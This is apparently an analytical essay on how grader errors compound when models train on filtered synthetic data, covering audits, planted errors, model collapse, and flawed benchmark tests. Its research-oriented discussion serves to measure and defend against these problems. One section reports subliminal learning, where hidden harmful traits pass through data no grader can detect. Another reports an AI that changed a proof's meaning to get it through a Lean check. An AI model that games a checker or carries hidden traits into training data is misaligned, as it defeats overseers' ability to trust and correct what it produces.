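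A latent-class model that assumed independence underestimated the total error rate, (1 − *s*) + *f*, in all 42 cases, by a median of 0.31. Its 95% intervals for *f* never contained the true value. The AI graders usually repeated their own verdicts, right or wrong, and the model's estimates counted this consistency as accuracy. On the easier part of the test, ten verdicts provided only as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones.

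Zhang and Martinez then added a parameter for the correlation between repeated verdicts, which generally requires at least five verdicts per item. On the easier part of the test, the new intervals for *f* contained the true value in 19 of 21 settings, but they were 0.53 wide on average. An interval from 0.10 to 0.63 reflects the uncertainty better but is too wide for a developer to determine whether errors will grow.

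This experiment is closer to asking one person the same question ten times than to using a panel. Different people probably share fewer mistakes, so the bias should be smaller for them. But different AI models do share many mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, three leading models from different companies all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, looked for a way to detect such dependence without an answer key. In the formulas above, *T*/*c*₁₂ equals (1 − 2*p*)*J*₃. With four or more graders, this value for the third grader should stay the same when any other pair replaces the first two. If it differs between pairs, the graders' mistakes aren't independent. FUSE converts each AI grader's scores into verdicts so as to make these differences small. It usually chose better answers than a simple average or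 a majority vote, while an older method that assumes independence did worse than a simple average in seven of ten settings.

But graders can pass this check even if their mistakes aren't independent. If they are all equally accurate and all accept the same wrong items, every pair gives the same result, so the check doesn't detect the problem.

Some items also don't fit into two classes. According to *AGORA* (2026), when quality varies continuously, Dawid and Skene's method retains some error no matter how many items the graders judge. This matters for ratings of helpfulness or style, but less for judging whether a drug dose is safe or unsafe.

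A small number of known answers can improve the estimates more than a better statistical model can. According to a summary by the US health research agency NIH, follow-up work by Albert and Dodd found that knowing the truth for even a small percentage of cases makes the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. When Zhang and Martinez revealed the right answers for 10% of items, the average error in the estimated share of right items fell from 0.122 to 0.027 in settings where *J* was positive. They chose those items to have nearly the same share of right answers as the whole set, which made the improvement look larger than it would have with a random sample. The labels also didn't help the model judge the remaining items individually.

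### Planted errors

The most direct way to measure *f* is to plant items with known errors among those a grader reads and count how many the grader accepts. A grader who accepts 60 of 300 planted errors has an estimated *f* of 0.20, with a 95% interval from about 0.15 to 0.25.

If the grader accepts none of the 300 planted errors, *f* could still be above zero. A grader with an *f* of 1% would reject all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the developer can be 95% confident that *f* is at most about 1%. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on *f* is about 3/*n* when the grader accepts none of *n* planted errors.

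To show with 95% confidence that *f* is below 0.045, the strict limit for a carry-over factor of 10, a developer needs to plant about 66 errors and have the grader accept none of them. But a grader with a true *f* of 0.02 would pass that test only 26% of the time, so a useful test must be larger and allow the grader to accept a few errors. Graders close to the limit need much larger tests. If *f* is 0.20 and the limit is 0.225, it takes about 700 planted errors to show with 95% confidence that *f* is below the limit.

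The limit also holds only for the mix of errors in the test. If 15 of the 300 planted errors concern outdated advice and the grader rejects all 15, *f* for outdated advice could still be as high as 18%.

Planted errors must therefore resemble the model's own. In the example where every grader misses a quarter of the wrong items, a developer who planted only errors that are easier to catch would measure an *f* of 0.10 instead of 0.325, nearly the same mistake as the latent-class model makes. Changing a number in a correct answer is an easy way to plant an error, but it can leave a contradiction that graders notice. Zhou and colleagues found that strong models' own errors are less likely to leave one.

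The developer should plant the model's wrong answers to questions with known answers, and errors that experts find among accepted items, rather than just reusing errors that graders have already rejected, which are the ones they can catch. Planted items should look like all the others, so that graders don't read them more carefully. The developer must remove them before training. Otherwise a grader with an *f* of 0.20 would add 60 of the 300 planted errors to the data.

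### From the acceptance rate to the error share

Once *s* and *f* are known, the acceptance rate reveals how many of the model's items were right. Solving the earlier formula *q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f* for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) proposed this correction for medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI graders. If a grader accepts 90% of correct items (*s* = 0.90), 20% of incorrect items (*f* = 0.20) and 76% of all items, the estimated share of items that are correct, *p*, is (0.76 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 80%.

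When few items are wrong, a small error in measuring *s* can greatly change the corrected error rate. Suppose the same grader accepts 86.5% of a better model's items. The formula gives 95% right, so 5% are wrong. If the developer had measured *s* as 0.88 instead of 0.90, the formula would give only 2.2% wrong, and at 0.86 it would give more than 100% right. A low *J* makes this worse because the formula divides by *J*. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the corrected figure can be further from the truth, on average, than the raw acceptance rate.

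### Expert audits

A developer can avoid the formula by asking experts to re-check a random sample of accepted items. This estimates the error rate in the data that will be used for training. In the earlier example, where 5.3% of accepted items are wrong, an audit of 300 would find about 16 errors and give a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 8% for the error rate. Unlike planted errors, these are mistakes that the model made and the grader missed.

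Auditing only accepted items doesn't measure *f*, because it leaves out the errors that the grader caught. Medicine has a similar problem because, as Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited*, doctors usually do confirmatory tests only on people who test positive. The remedy is to audit some rejected items too. In the example, the grader accepted 760 items, of which 40 were wrong, and rejected 240, of which 160 were wrong. Auditing a sample from each group would give estimates of the two error counts, and *f* is 40/(40 + 160), or 0.20.

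The same audit can correct the acceptance rate without assuming that *s* and *f* are the same for all items. Suppose graders accept 76% of a large batch, and an expert re-checks 500 items chosen at random from the whole batch. The expert finds 40 right items that the graders rejected and 20 wrong ones that they accepted. The graders therefore undercounted right items by 20 in 500, or four percentage points, so the corrected share of right items is 80%.

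Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, recommend a more refined version of this method when there is money for human labels. They compared it with a three-judge latent-class estimate in simulations. As the judges' errors became more dependent on one another, the average error of the latent-class estimate rose from 0.009 to 0.034, while the average error with a random human audit of 10% of cases stayed below 0.01.

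Their method allows experts to check uncertain items more often, provided every item has a known, positive chance of selection. For a panel, the uncertain items are mostly those the graders disagree on. In the simulations, the best allocation reduced the variance by only about 7% compared with a simple random audit, so a developer loses little by choosing the random audit.

Experts' own mistakes distort an audit's results. If 5.3% of accepted items are wrong, an expert who rejects 2% of right items and accepts 5% of wrong ones will put the figure at 6.9%. A worse problem is that an expert who shares the graders' misconception will miss the same errors they did.

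### Testing each generation

A grader's error rates measured on one model's answers may not apply to another's. Fiedler had Gemma 4 31B judge answers to biology questions, and its *J* was 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics questions, the two values were similar, at 0.67 and 0.64. In biology, using one set of error rates for both models could lead someone to conclude confidently that the less accurate model was better.

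Ameur and colleagues cite an even larger difference for AI judges that checked whether software agents had completed web tasks. The judges accepted 84% to 88% of successful attempts when the attempts were short, but only 18% to 48% when they were long. Human graders might also miss more correct answers when a new generation of models writes longer ones, although neither study tested people.

Grader error rates measured on an older model can make a new model look better than it is. If the new model gets 95% of items right, but *f*, the share of wrong items that graders accept, has risen from 0.20 to 0.50, the graders accept 88% of all items. With the old *f*, the Rogan-Gladen correction estimates that 2.9% of items are wrong, when the true share is 5%.

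A developer should therefore plant new errors, taken from the latest model, in every generation. With 300 planted errors per generation, a rise in *f* from 0.20 to 0.30 would be statistically significant about four times in five. Smaller rises are easier to miss, but combining results from several generations to get a larger sample would hide changes between them.

The developer should also decide in advance how long each audit will last, because a developer who stops as soon as the results look good will often stop too early. Ameur and colleagues simulated audits, recalculating an ordinary 95% interval after every case. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. The researchers also describe intervals that remain valid however often they are checked, but these are wider and apply only while the model stays the same, so each new generation of the model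 needs a new audit.

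## What grading cannot repair

If a grader accepts every right item and no wrong ones, then *s* is 1, *f* is 0 and *R* is 0. The error share stays at *d*, the new errors that each model makes even with flawless data. A model can still get worse, because grading only removes items, judging each one separately by a standard that someone chose.

### Fewer hard questions

A perfect grader accepts every right answer, so it doesn't change the mix of right answers to any one question, but it does shift the mix of questions toward those the model usually gets right. If a model answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and gets 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right, only 10% of the accepted answers will be to hard questions.

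*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) had a small Qwen model attempt each of 100 counting problems 192 times, and a program kept the attempts with the correct answer. About a third of the problems were hard for the model, and they accounted for only 595 of the 7,961 accepted attempts, or 7%. Five problems had none. Chaudhry then trained models on three datasets filtered this way. Their accuracy on new problems, averaged over several attempts, rose from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%, perhaps partly because they learned the answer format. On the hard problems, they got 23% to 30% right, compared with 29% before training, though Chaudhry scored only each model's most likely answer there.

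Reinforcement learning with the same checker raised average accuracy further, to between 70% and 77%. But the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 98% before training to about 96%. That drop is too small to mean much on 100 problems, but the results together suggest that training made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve.

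Even when grading improves accuracy, variety can shrink over several generations. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), Guo, Wu and Yiu had LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, write 50,000 passages in each of ten generations. In one version, a larger model scored the passages and kept the best 70% for training. Accuracy on a test of new sentence structures rose from 34% to 41%, but irregular verb forms, such as "wrung", declined by 15.3%. Without this filter, accuracy fell to 21% and irregular forms declined by 42.7%. Keeping a random 70% did not preserve sentence structure any better than keeping everything, so the benefit came from judging quality.

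### Picking favourites

People who check synthetic data often pick the item they like best instead of accepting every correct one. Midjourney, for example, offers users several images for each request, and one public dataset contains the images they picked. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens if each new model trains on such choices.

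They assume that every image has a score *r* for its appeal, and that a person who sees *k* images picks image *i* with probability

exp(*r*ᵢ) / [exp(*r*₁) + … + exp(*r*ₖ)]

They prove that the average of exp(*r*) then rises in every round by at least

((*k* − 1)/*k*) × (variance of exp(*r*)) / (highest possible exp(*r*))

The average score keeps rising as long as some images are more appealing than others. It stops rising only when every image has the top score and the variance is zero.

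Even a slight preference can eventually make one style dominate. Suppose two styles differ in appeal by 0.1, so that people who compare one image of each pick the favoured style 52.5% of the time. If they choose from a very large number of images, each round of selection multiplies the odds of the favoured style by exp(0.1), or about 1.11. After 50 rounds, an even split becomes 148 to 1.

The same theory shows why accepting or rejecting answers is safer than picking a favourite. The loop converges to the top-scoring answers in the original output, in their original proportions relative to each other. If all correct answers score the same, they all remain. But this result assumes unlimited data, and in real batches rare answers can still disappear by chance.

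Ferbach and colleagues also tested the theory on small pictures in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, with an automatic classifier in place of people. The classifier favoured pictures it could classify confidently, whatever the class, but it was more confident about some classes than others, so the classes became more and more unequal. When real photographs made up two-thirds of each training set, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average score rose before levelling off.

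Real data therefore help, but the guarantee is narrow. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of the real data if the chosen images make up less than 1/*k* of each training set, where *k* is the number of images people choose from. With four images, that is less than a quarter. The proof also assumes that people's tastes don't change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops that assumption and finds that preferences can drift along with the model, though real data still have a stabilising effect.

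### How unfamiliar right answers disappear

Graders who only accept or reject answers can also favour some kinds of right answer over others. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes evidence that people favour familiar text when they produce preference data, which is called typicality bias. Suppose 80% of a model's right answers take a familiar approach and 20% an unfamiliar one, and graders accept 95% of the familiar answers but only 70% of the unfamiliar ones because they are less sure of them. If each new model reproduces the proportions in its training data, each round multiplies the odds that a right answer is unfamiliar by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74.

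| Generation | Unfamiliar share of right answers | Average *s* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 15.6% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 9.1% | 0.93 |
| 5 | 5.2% | 0.94 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 0.95 |

This can happen even if no wrong answer passes. The graders seem to improve, because the model writes fewer and fewer of the answers they wrongly reject. A developer who tracked only *s* and *f* would see no sign of a problem.

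Mixing in human-written answers keeps the share of answers that take the unfamiliar approach from falling to zero. If human-written answers make up a tenth of each training set, and a fifth of them take the unfamiliar approach, its share settles at about 6%. If they make up half, it settles at about 16%. Human data can therefore restore variety, but a small amount restores only some of it, and the data must include the unfamiliar approach.

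Other remedies have less evidence. A developer can set quotas, as Yi and colleagues did for each digit so that the easily generated digits would not dominate, but quotas protect only the categories someone thought to list. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) divided a fixed amount of data among several models that trained on their collective output. One or two models did best at first but soon got worse, and four did best over ten rounds. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) trained a model on series of different solutions to the same problem, but its experiments covered only one cycle of training.

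How a developer uses the verdicts may matter as much as these remedies. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Liu's finding that training on example answers preserved variety, while training directly on preferences reduced it. Filtering selects example answers to train on, so it should narrow a model more slowly than training on preferences.

### Traits that no reader can see

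Number sequences written by a model can pass a format check and still carry a preference for owls, as Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls, had it continue number sequences, and removed anything that wasn't a number. They then trained a second copy of the same base model, the student, on what was left. The student named owls as its favourite animal more often, even though it never saw the instruction. The researchers reported similar effects with computer code and written-out reasoning, and for harmful behaviour as well as favourite animals.

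Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and extended it to actors and politicians. In the most striking case, a Qwen student answered "Donald Trump" about 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on output from a teacher without that preference. They also trained a statistical classifier to distinguish sequences from a teacher with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones. Given one of each, it would correctly identify the panda teacher's sequence only 53% of the time.

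A human reader would probably do no better. Every sequence is correct, so kappa, planted errors and expert audits would not reveal the problem, and adding graders would not help. But the effect is not universal. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that it was weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers. Training on numbers from a teacher that favored a particular animal made some animals less popular, and one of the three models, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect.

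### Does a different source model help?

Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer through numbers when the teacher and student had different base models. Their explanation is that two copies of a model respond to training in related ways, so a student with the same base model that learns to imitate the teacher's numbers also moves towards the teacher in general, including its preferences. Developers often train each new generation from the same base model, so the teacher and student in a training loop can easily share one.

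An obvious solution is to have a different model write the data, and there is good support for this. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters answered ordinary instructions, and students were trained on its answers. A student with the same base model as the teacher improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points in one set-up and 32.5 in another. A Nemotron student, which had a different base, scored 9.5%, about the same as before training, although it reached 80.9% when trained on the task directly.

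Later work shows that using a teacher that started from a different model than the student reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small students on numbers generated by teachers that favoured a particular animal. When teacher and student started from the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had been trained on their original data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points, though the largest increase was still 61 points.

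Some transfer between different models may also be visible. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which a preference, for example for the United Kingdom, passed between model families through answers to ordinary instructions. Follow-up work found subtle traces of the preference in those answers, which people and AI judges could often spot. Graders might catch such traces if someone told them what to look for.

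Researchers have also argued about whether the effect depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small add-on and takes less compute. The effect also usually weakened or vanished when the model's standing instructions changed after training. Feng, Springer and colleagues showed that the result for full training depends on the amount of data. With 25,800 examples from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, and a fully trained student did so only 3% of the time. With 500,000 examples, full training also transferred the preference strongly. This hidden signal therefore gets stronger in a larger dataset, where random grading mistakes tend to cancel out.

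Most of these experiments involve simple preferences and a single step from teacher to student, so they don't show whether a trait would grow over many generations. They do suggest that a developer could look for a trait in the student's behaviour, where it shows even when it can't be seen in the data. The developer could train a second model on data from an unrelated source and compare its behaviour with the student's.

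### The wrong instructions

Graders can also follow their instructions perfectly when the instructions are wrong. Suppose a patient describes a sudden, extremely severe headache, and the model recommends rest, water and a safe dose of a painkiller. It doesn't mention that such a headache can be a sign of bleeding in the brain and needs emergency care. The graders have been told to check whether the answer contains a false statement, and they all accept it because it contains none.

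The graders' verdicts are reliable, meaning that different graders, or the same grader on another day, would agree, but they aren't valid, because they don't measure whether the advice is safe, which is what the developer cares about. Kappa measures only reliability, so it wouldn't reveal this problem. Planted errors wouldn't reveal it either if they were all false statements.

Omissions are a large part of the danger in medical advice. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested AI systems on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. According to a summary in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. If graders caught every false statement but no omissions, *f* would therefore be above 0.8 for severe errors. For the omissions alone, *f* would be 1, the same as with no grading.

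*IatroBench* (2026) offers evidence for the same conclusion, although an AI judge assigned its scores. GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 for harm from what its answers left out and 0.09 for harm from what they contained. Anthropic's Claude Opus scored 0.79 and 0.16.

The natural remedy is a better guideline, and there is some evidence from mathematics that this can work. A checker that looks only at the final answer will pass a solution in which two mistakes cancel out, and the next model may learn both. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) checked the steps as well. In the first round, about 78% of solutions passed the answer check but only about 52% passed the reasoning check. Some of the difference may be good solutions, because the method can filter too aggressively in early rounds, according to the paper. The checker was a program, and people may check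 the steps less consistently.

Revising a guideline helps only if someone notices what is missing. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback, warns that people who see a text by itself may rate it highly because they don't think of better alternatives. Graders who write their own answer first would more easily spot a missing warning. A specialist who reviews accepted answers without the guideline, and asks only what would happen to the patient, could find omissions that the guideline's writers never considered. After revising the guideline, the developer would have to regrade earlier batches still in the training data, because graders accepted them under the old instructions.

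## Mathematics, code and other answers that can be checked

For a sum or a computer program, a developer can often replace human graders with an automatic checker, such as an answer key or a set of tests. People then review the checker instead of every item. The public leaderboard of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can verify, works this way. Reviewers read each new problem once, and a program verifies every submitted solution.

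Reviewers can make many more mistakes if they check the tests instead of the programs. Suppose a developer has a set of tests for each of 1,000 programming tasks. The sets for 200 tasks are too lenient and accept half of all wrong programs, while the other 800 accept none. A reviewer with *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.10 approves 720 of the sound sets and 20 of the lenient ones. The approved sets accept about 1.4% of wrong programs overall. If the reviewer had checked the programs with the same error rates, 10% of the wrong ones would have passed. The reviewer could approve 36% of the lenient sets and still keep the tests' *f* at 0.045, the strict limit when the carry-over factor *a* is 10.

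A bad test makes the same mistake in every generation, whereas a careless human checker might catch it the next time. But once someone finds the flaw, the developer can fix the test and rerun it on all the old data with little effort.

People write the answer keys and tests, and they get many of them wrong. How much this matters depends on whether the mistakes let wrong answers into the training data or reject correct ones.

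### Final answers in mathematics

Checkers that compare a final answer with a key rarely accept a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi report that in mathematics at least 99% of the answers these checkers accept are right, although the checkers reject 7% to 14% of right answers on average. If half of a model's answers are right, *f* is about 0.01 or lower, well within the strict limit for an *a* of 10.

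Most of the false rejections come from differences in notation, as when a checker looks for "1/2" and the model writes "0.5". In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were right. Another audit found that four set-ups of common checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same rewritten but still correct answers. It also found that one checker accepted whole-number answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more. A model trained on such answers could learn to be imprecise with large numbers.

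Replacing the fixed rules with an AI judge can make checking less accurate. On a standard set of 500 problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The language model's error rates give an *R* of 0.80 if *a* is 2 and 2.0 if *a* is 5.

People have also labelled the individual steps of model-written solutions in the PRM800K dataset, and Gupta and Joshi put the share of wrong labels at about 20%. That figure combines false acceptances and false rejections, so it bounds *f* only loosely. If half of the steps were wrong, *f* could be anything from 0 to 0.40.

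Checking answers against a key also doesn't test the reasoning behind them. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had people grade full solutions to problems with known answers. When a solution needed a valid proof as well as the right answer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its accuracy and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%.

### Written proofs

The same project provides some of the best evidence on human graders. Thirteen judges, all former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their countries' selection for it, marked 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. They had official solutions for many problems and could decline to grade a proof. The work took four weeks, so each judge graded about 15 proofs a day, far slower than the SafeMed-R1 physicians worked.

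Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If their mistakes were independent and equally common in both directions, each judge was wrong about 5% of the time. But most of the disagreements happened because one judge overlooked an error, which is a false acceptance. Only 57% of the proofs were wrong, so if all the mistakes were false acceptances, *f* was about 0.09.

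Both figures depend on the judges making errors independently. If one wrong proof in ten looked right to every judge, the judges could still agree 90.4% of the time, but *f* would be 0.19. The table gives *R* for each case and for a harder task discussed below.

| Graders and assumption | *f* | *a* = 1 | *a* = 2 | *a* = 5 | *a* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad judges, mistakes equal in both directions | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
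| Olympiad judges, false acceptances only | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Olympiad judges, with some shared mistakes | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 1.94 |
| Experts looking for faulty logic in research proofs | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.34 | 2.67 |

These judges would stop errors from growing for any *a* up to 5, though only just if they share mistakes. For an *a* of 10, whether they would do so depends on how much their mistakes overlap, which double grading cannot measure. By 2025, the language model GPT-5 could judge the proofs with 90.8% accuracy, about the same as a person.

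Research mathematics is harder to grade. For *IMProofBench* (2025), several experts independently graded answers to 18 research-level questions. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the answer contained incorrect logic. At that second level of agreement, graders must have been wrong about the logic at least a sixth of the time on average, or about 21% of the time if their mistakes were independent and equally common in both directions (last row of the table). Some disagreements arose because a grader wrongly rejected an answer, not knowing that a theorem the model had cited exists and applies.

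Experts may agree much less often on finer scales, but a developer who needs only a yes or a no can ignore any disagreement in which both grades fall on the same side of the pass mark. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two experts graded 65 answers and gave exactly the same grade to only 32.3% of them. The *IMProofBench* experts gave the same score for overall progress, from 0 to 3, in 56.2% of comparisons, and were within one point in 89.6%.

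### Errors that expert readers missed for decades

The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians published its proof in more than 500 articles totaling some 15,000 pages. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math completed a version in Lean, software that checks every step. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), most of the problems this exposed were minor, such as typing errors or missing conditions, but 34 were noteworthy departures from the published record, or about one for every 440 pages.

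The most serious error was in a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, says that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Axiom's team (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*) proved the theorem in a different way.

The 34 problems can't be turned into a false acceptance rate, because there is no count of the wrong arguments that referees and colleagues caught before publication. But these articles had specialist readers for decades, so the problems do limit the accuracy a developer can expect from experts who grade 15 proofs a day. The grading standard also matters, because the old article's theorem is true but its proof doesn't work, so it should pass only if graders are checking the theorem alone.

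### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

Once Lean accepts a proof, people no longer need to look for gaps in it, unless Lean itself has a bug (developers fixed one in 2026). They still have to judge whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The two-line version covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

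A Lean expert would immediately notice if a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem didn't require the numbers to be positive. The statement that Anthropic proved in 2026 includes this requirement and is only a few lines long; *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reproduces it. The proof takes 13 million lines of code, and its intermediate results don't always match the papers they cite, but a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem holds can ignore all of that code.

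The statement of the group classification takes more work to check, because it rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions. That is far less than the 43.1 million lines of the proof, but Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The post argues that the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. This is reasonable, since a mistake in a definition would often make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. But a proof doesn't protect against a mistake that makes the theorem too easy. For example, if a definition required numbers to be both even and odd, any claim about all such numbers would be true, because there are none.

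Such mistakes get past reviewers. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five collections of formal problems that reported 4,833 defects, including empty statements of this kind and statements that nobody could prove. *Vero* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can write verified software, allows for the possibility that a specification no program could satisfy survives review by the people who assemble the test. It lets the agent submit a formal proof that the specification is impossible, so the computer checks part of the reviewers' work. None of these audits measured how often a person who reads a formal statement wrongly approves it, so they give no value of *f* to compare with the limits.

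A simpler mistake is to assume that a paper's Lean code proves its main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Of the 290 results with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 (13%) where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a developer who accepted every paper with Lean code would accept those theorems unchecked.

The amount of human checking also depends on which version of a proof the next model trains on. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the proof's meaning to get Lean to accept it. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The Lean proof is still valid, but it doesn't confirm the written one. A developer who trains on Lean proofs therefore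 needs people to check only the statements being proved, while one who trains on written proofs still needs someone to grade each proof, or at least compare it with its translation.

### Programs and the tests that grade them

There is little direct evidence on how well people judge model-written programs. In the disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues, participants misjudged 31% of programs even before the models had trained on human approval. If they made both kinds of mistake equally often, *R* would be 0.91 when *a* is 2 and 2.3 when *a* is 5.

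Developers mostly rely on tests instead, and several groups have audited the tests in SWE-bench. In each SWE-bench task, a model receives a real software project and a description of a problem, and its fix is run against hidden tests that come from the original programmers' fix. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified.

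OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because a model often failed them. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Even if all 1,199 tasks that the first panel excluded were flawed, the panel still let through 82 of 1,281 flawed tasks, so its *f* was at least 0.06. The true figure is probably higher, because the second review skipped the tasks that the model usually passed.

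Most of these flaws made the tests too strict. One task is to stop a web form from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The tests pass only if the program returns exactly "0-0-0" for such a year, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix can fail. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) give this example in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, where they used two AI models to look for such tests. Together, the models caught 89% of the tasks whose tests human audits had found too strict, and wrongly flagged 4% of sound tasks. The models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor.

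Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests, and 61% of 2,186 previously rejected fixes passed. Some of those fixes may be wrong, since 29% of rejected fixes also passed when the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged.

Lenient tests are more dangerous for training data, and an audit that starts from a model's failures will tend to miss them because they let wrong programs pass. *TestJack* (2026) describes an AI auditor that starts from the passes and looks for reproducible evidence that an accepted program is wrong. In 1,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, 805 passed the tests, and the auditor refuted 61 of those. Even if all 195 failed attempts were wrong, the tests accepted 61 of 256 wrong programs, so *f* is at least 0.24. The same calculation for SWE-bench Pro also gives 0.24.

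At that rate, *R* is 0.48 for an *a* of 2, 1.19 for 5 and 2.4 for 10. If 40% of the failed programs were in fact right, which Aggarwal and Hu's results make plausible, then *s* is 0.91, *f* is 0.34, and *R* rises to 0.76, 1.9 and 3.8 for the same values of *a*. Tests screened by skilled engineers would therefore hold errors down if *a* were 2, but not if it were 5. However, OpenAI's screening focused on removing underspecified descriptions and tests that reject good fixes, rather than on this problem.

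This estimate depends on how thorough the checking is. Aggarwal and Hu cite another project, SWE-ABS, whose stronger tests rejected about 20% of the programs from leading systems that SWE-bench Verified had accepted, compared with *TestJack*'s 7.6%.

Lenient tests are also the more common fault in some newer benchmarks. *Veritas* (2026) confirmed suspected flaws by running programs or answers through the official checkers. In one benchmark, the checkers for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong result or rejected a right one. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, the checkers for only 6 of 66 tasks accepted a corrupted result. People can evidently write much better tests than those in SWE-bench, which programmers wrote to confirm particular fixes.

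Reading the tests isn't enough to find all the bad ones. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), an AI agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, without running any code, and a person reviewed what it flagged. This found 161 suspect tasks. A separate study of why models failed found 54, of which 39 were not among those 161. In the review of SWE-bench Pro described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, five engineers per task judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for AI agents supervised by a researcher. People may be better at noticing what a test leaves out, or they may just be more willing to call it a fault.

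Flawed tasks are also hard to repair. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection that developers use for training, and counted a flaw only after reproducing it by running code. When the tests required something the task didn't state, the researchers tried to add the missing requirement without giving away the solution. Only 184 of 588 attempts passed their checks, and they removed the other tasks. Removing them is probably the right choice for a developer with plenty of tasks.

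### When the experts' answer is wrong

Science questions often have an answer key but no tests, and the key's accuracy depends on the expert who wrote it. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from specialists in many fields. *HLE-Verified* (2026) could confirm only 668 of them as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Revisions could be to a question's wording as well as its answer, so the share of wrong answers is lower than these numbers suggest. On items where the question or answer had been wrong, models scored 30 to 40 points higher after the corrections, which means that many right answers had been marked wrong under the old key.

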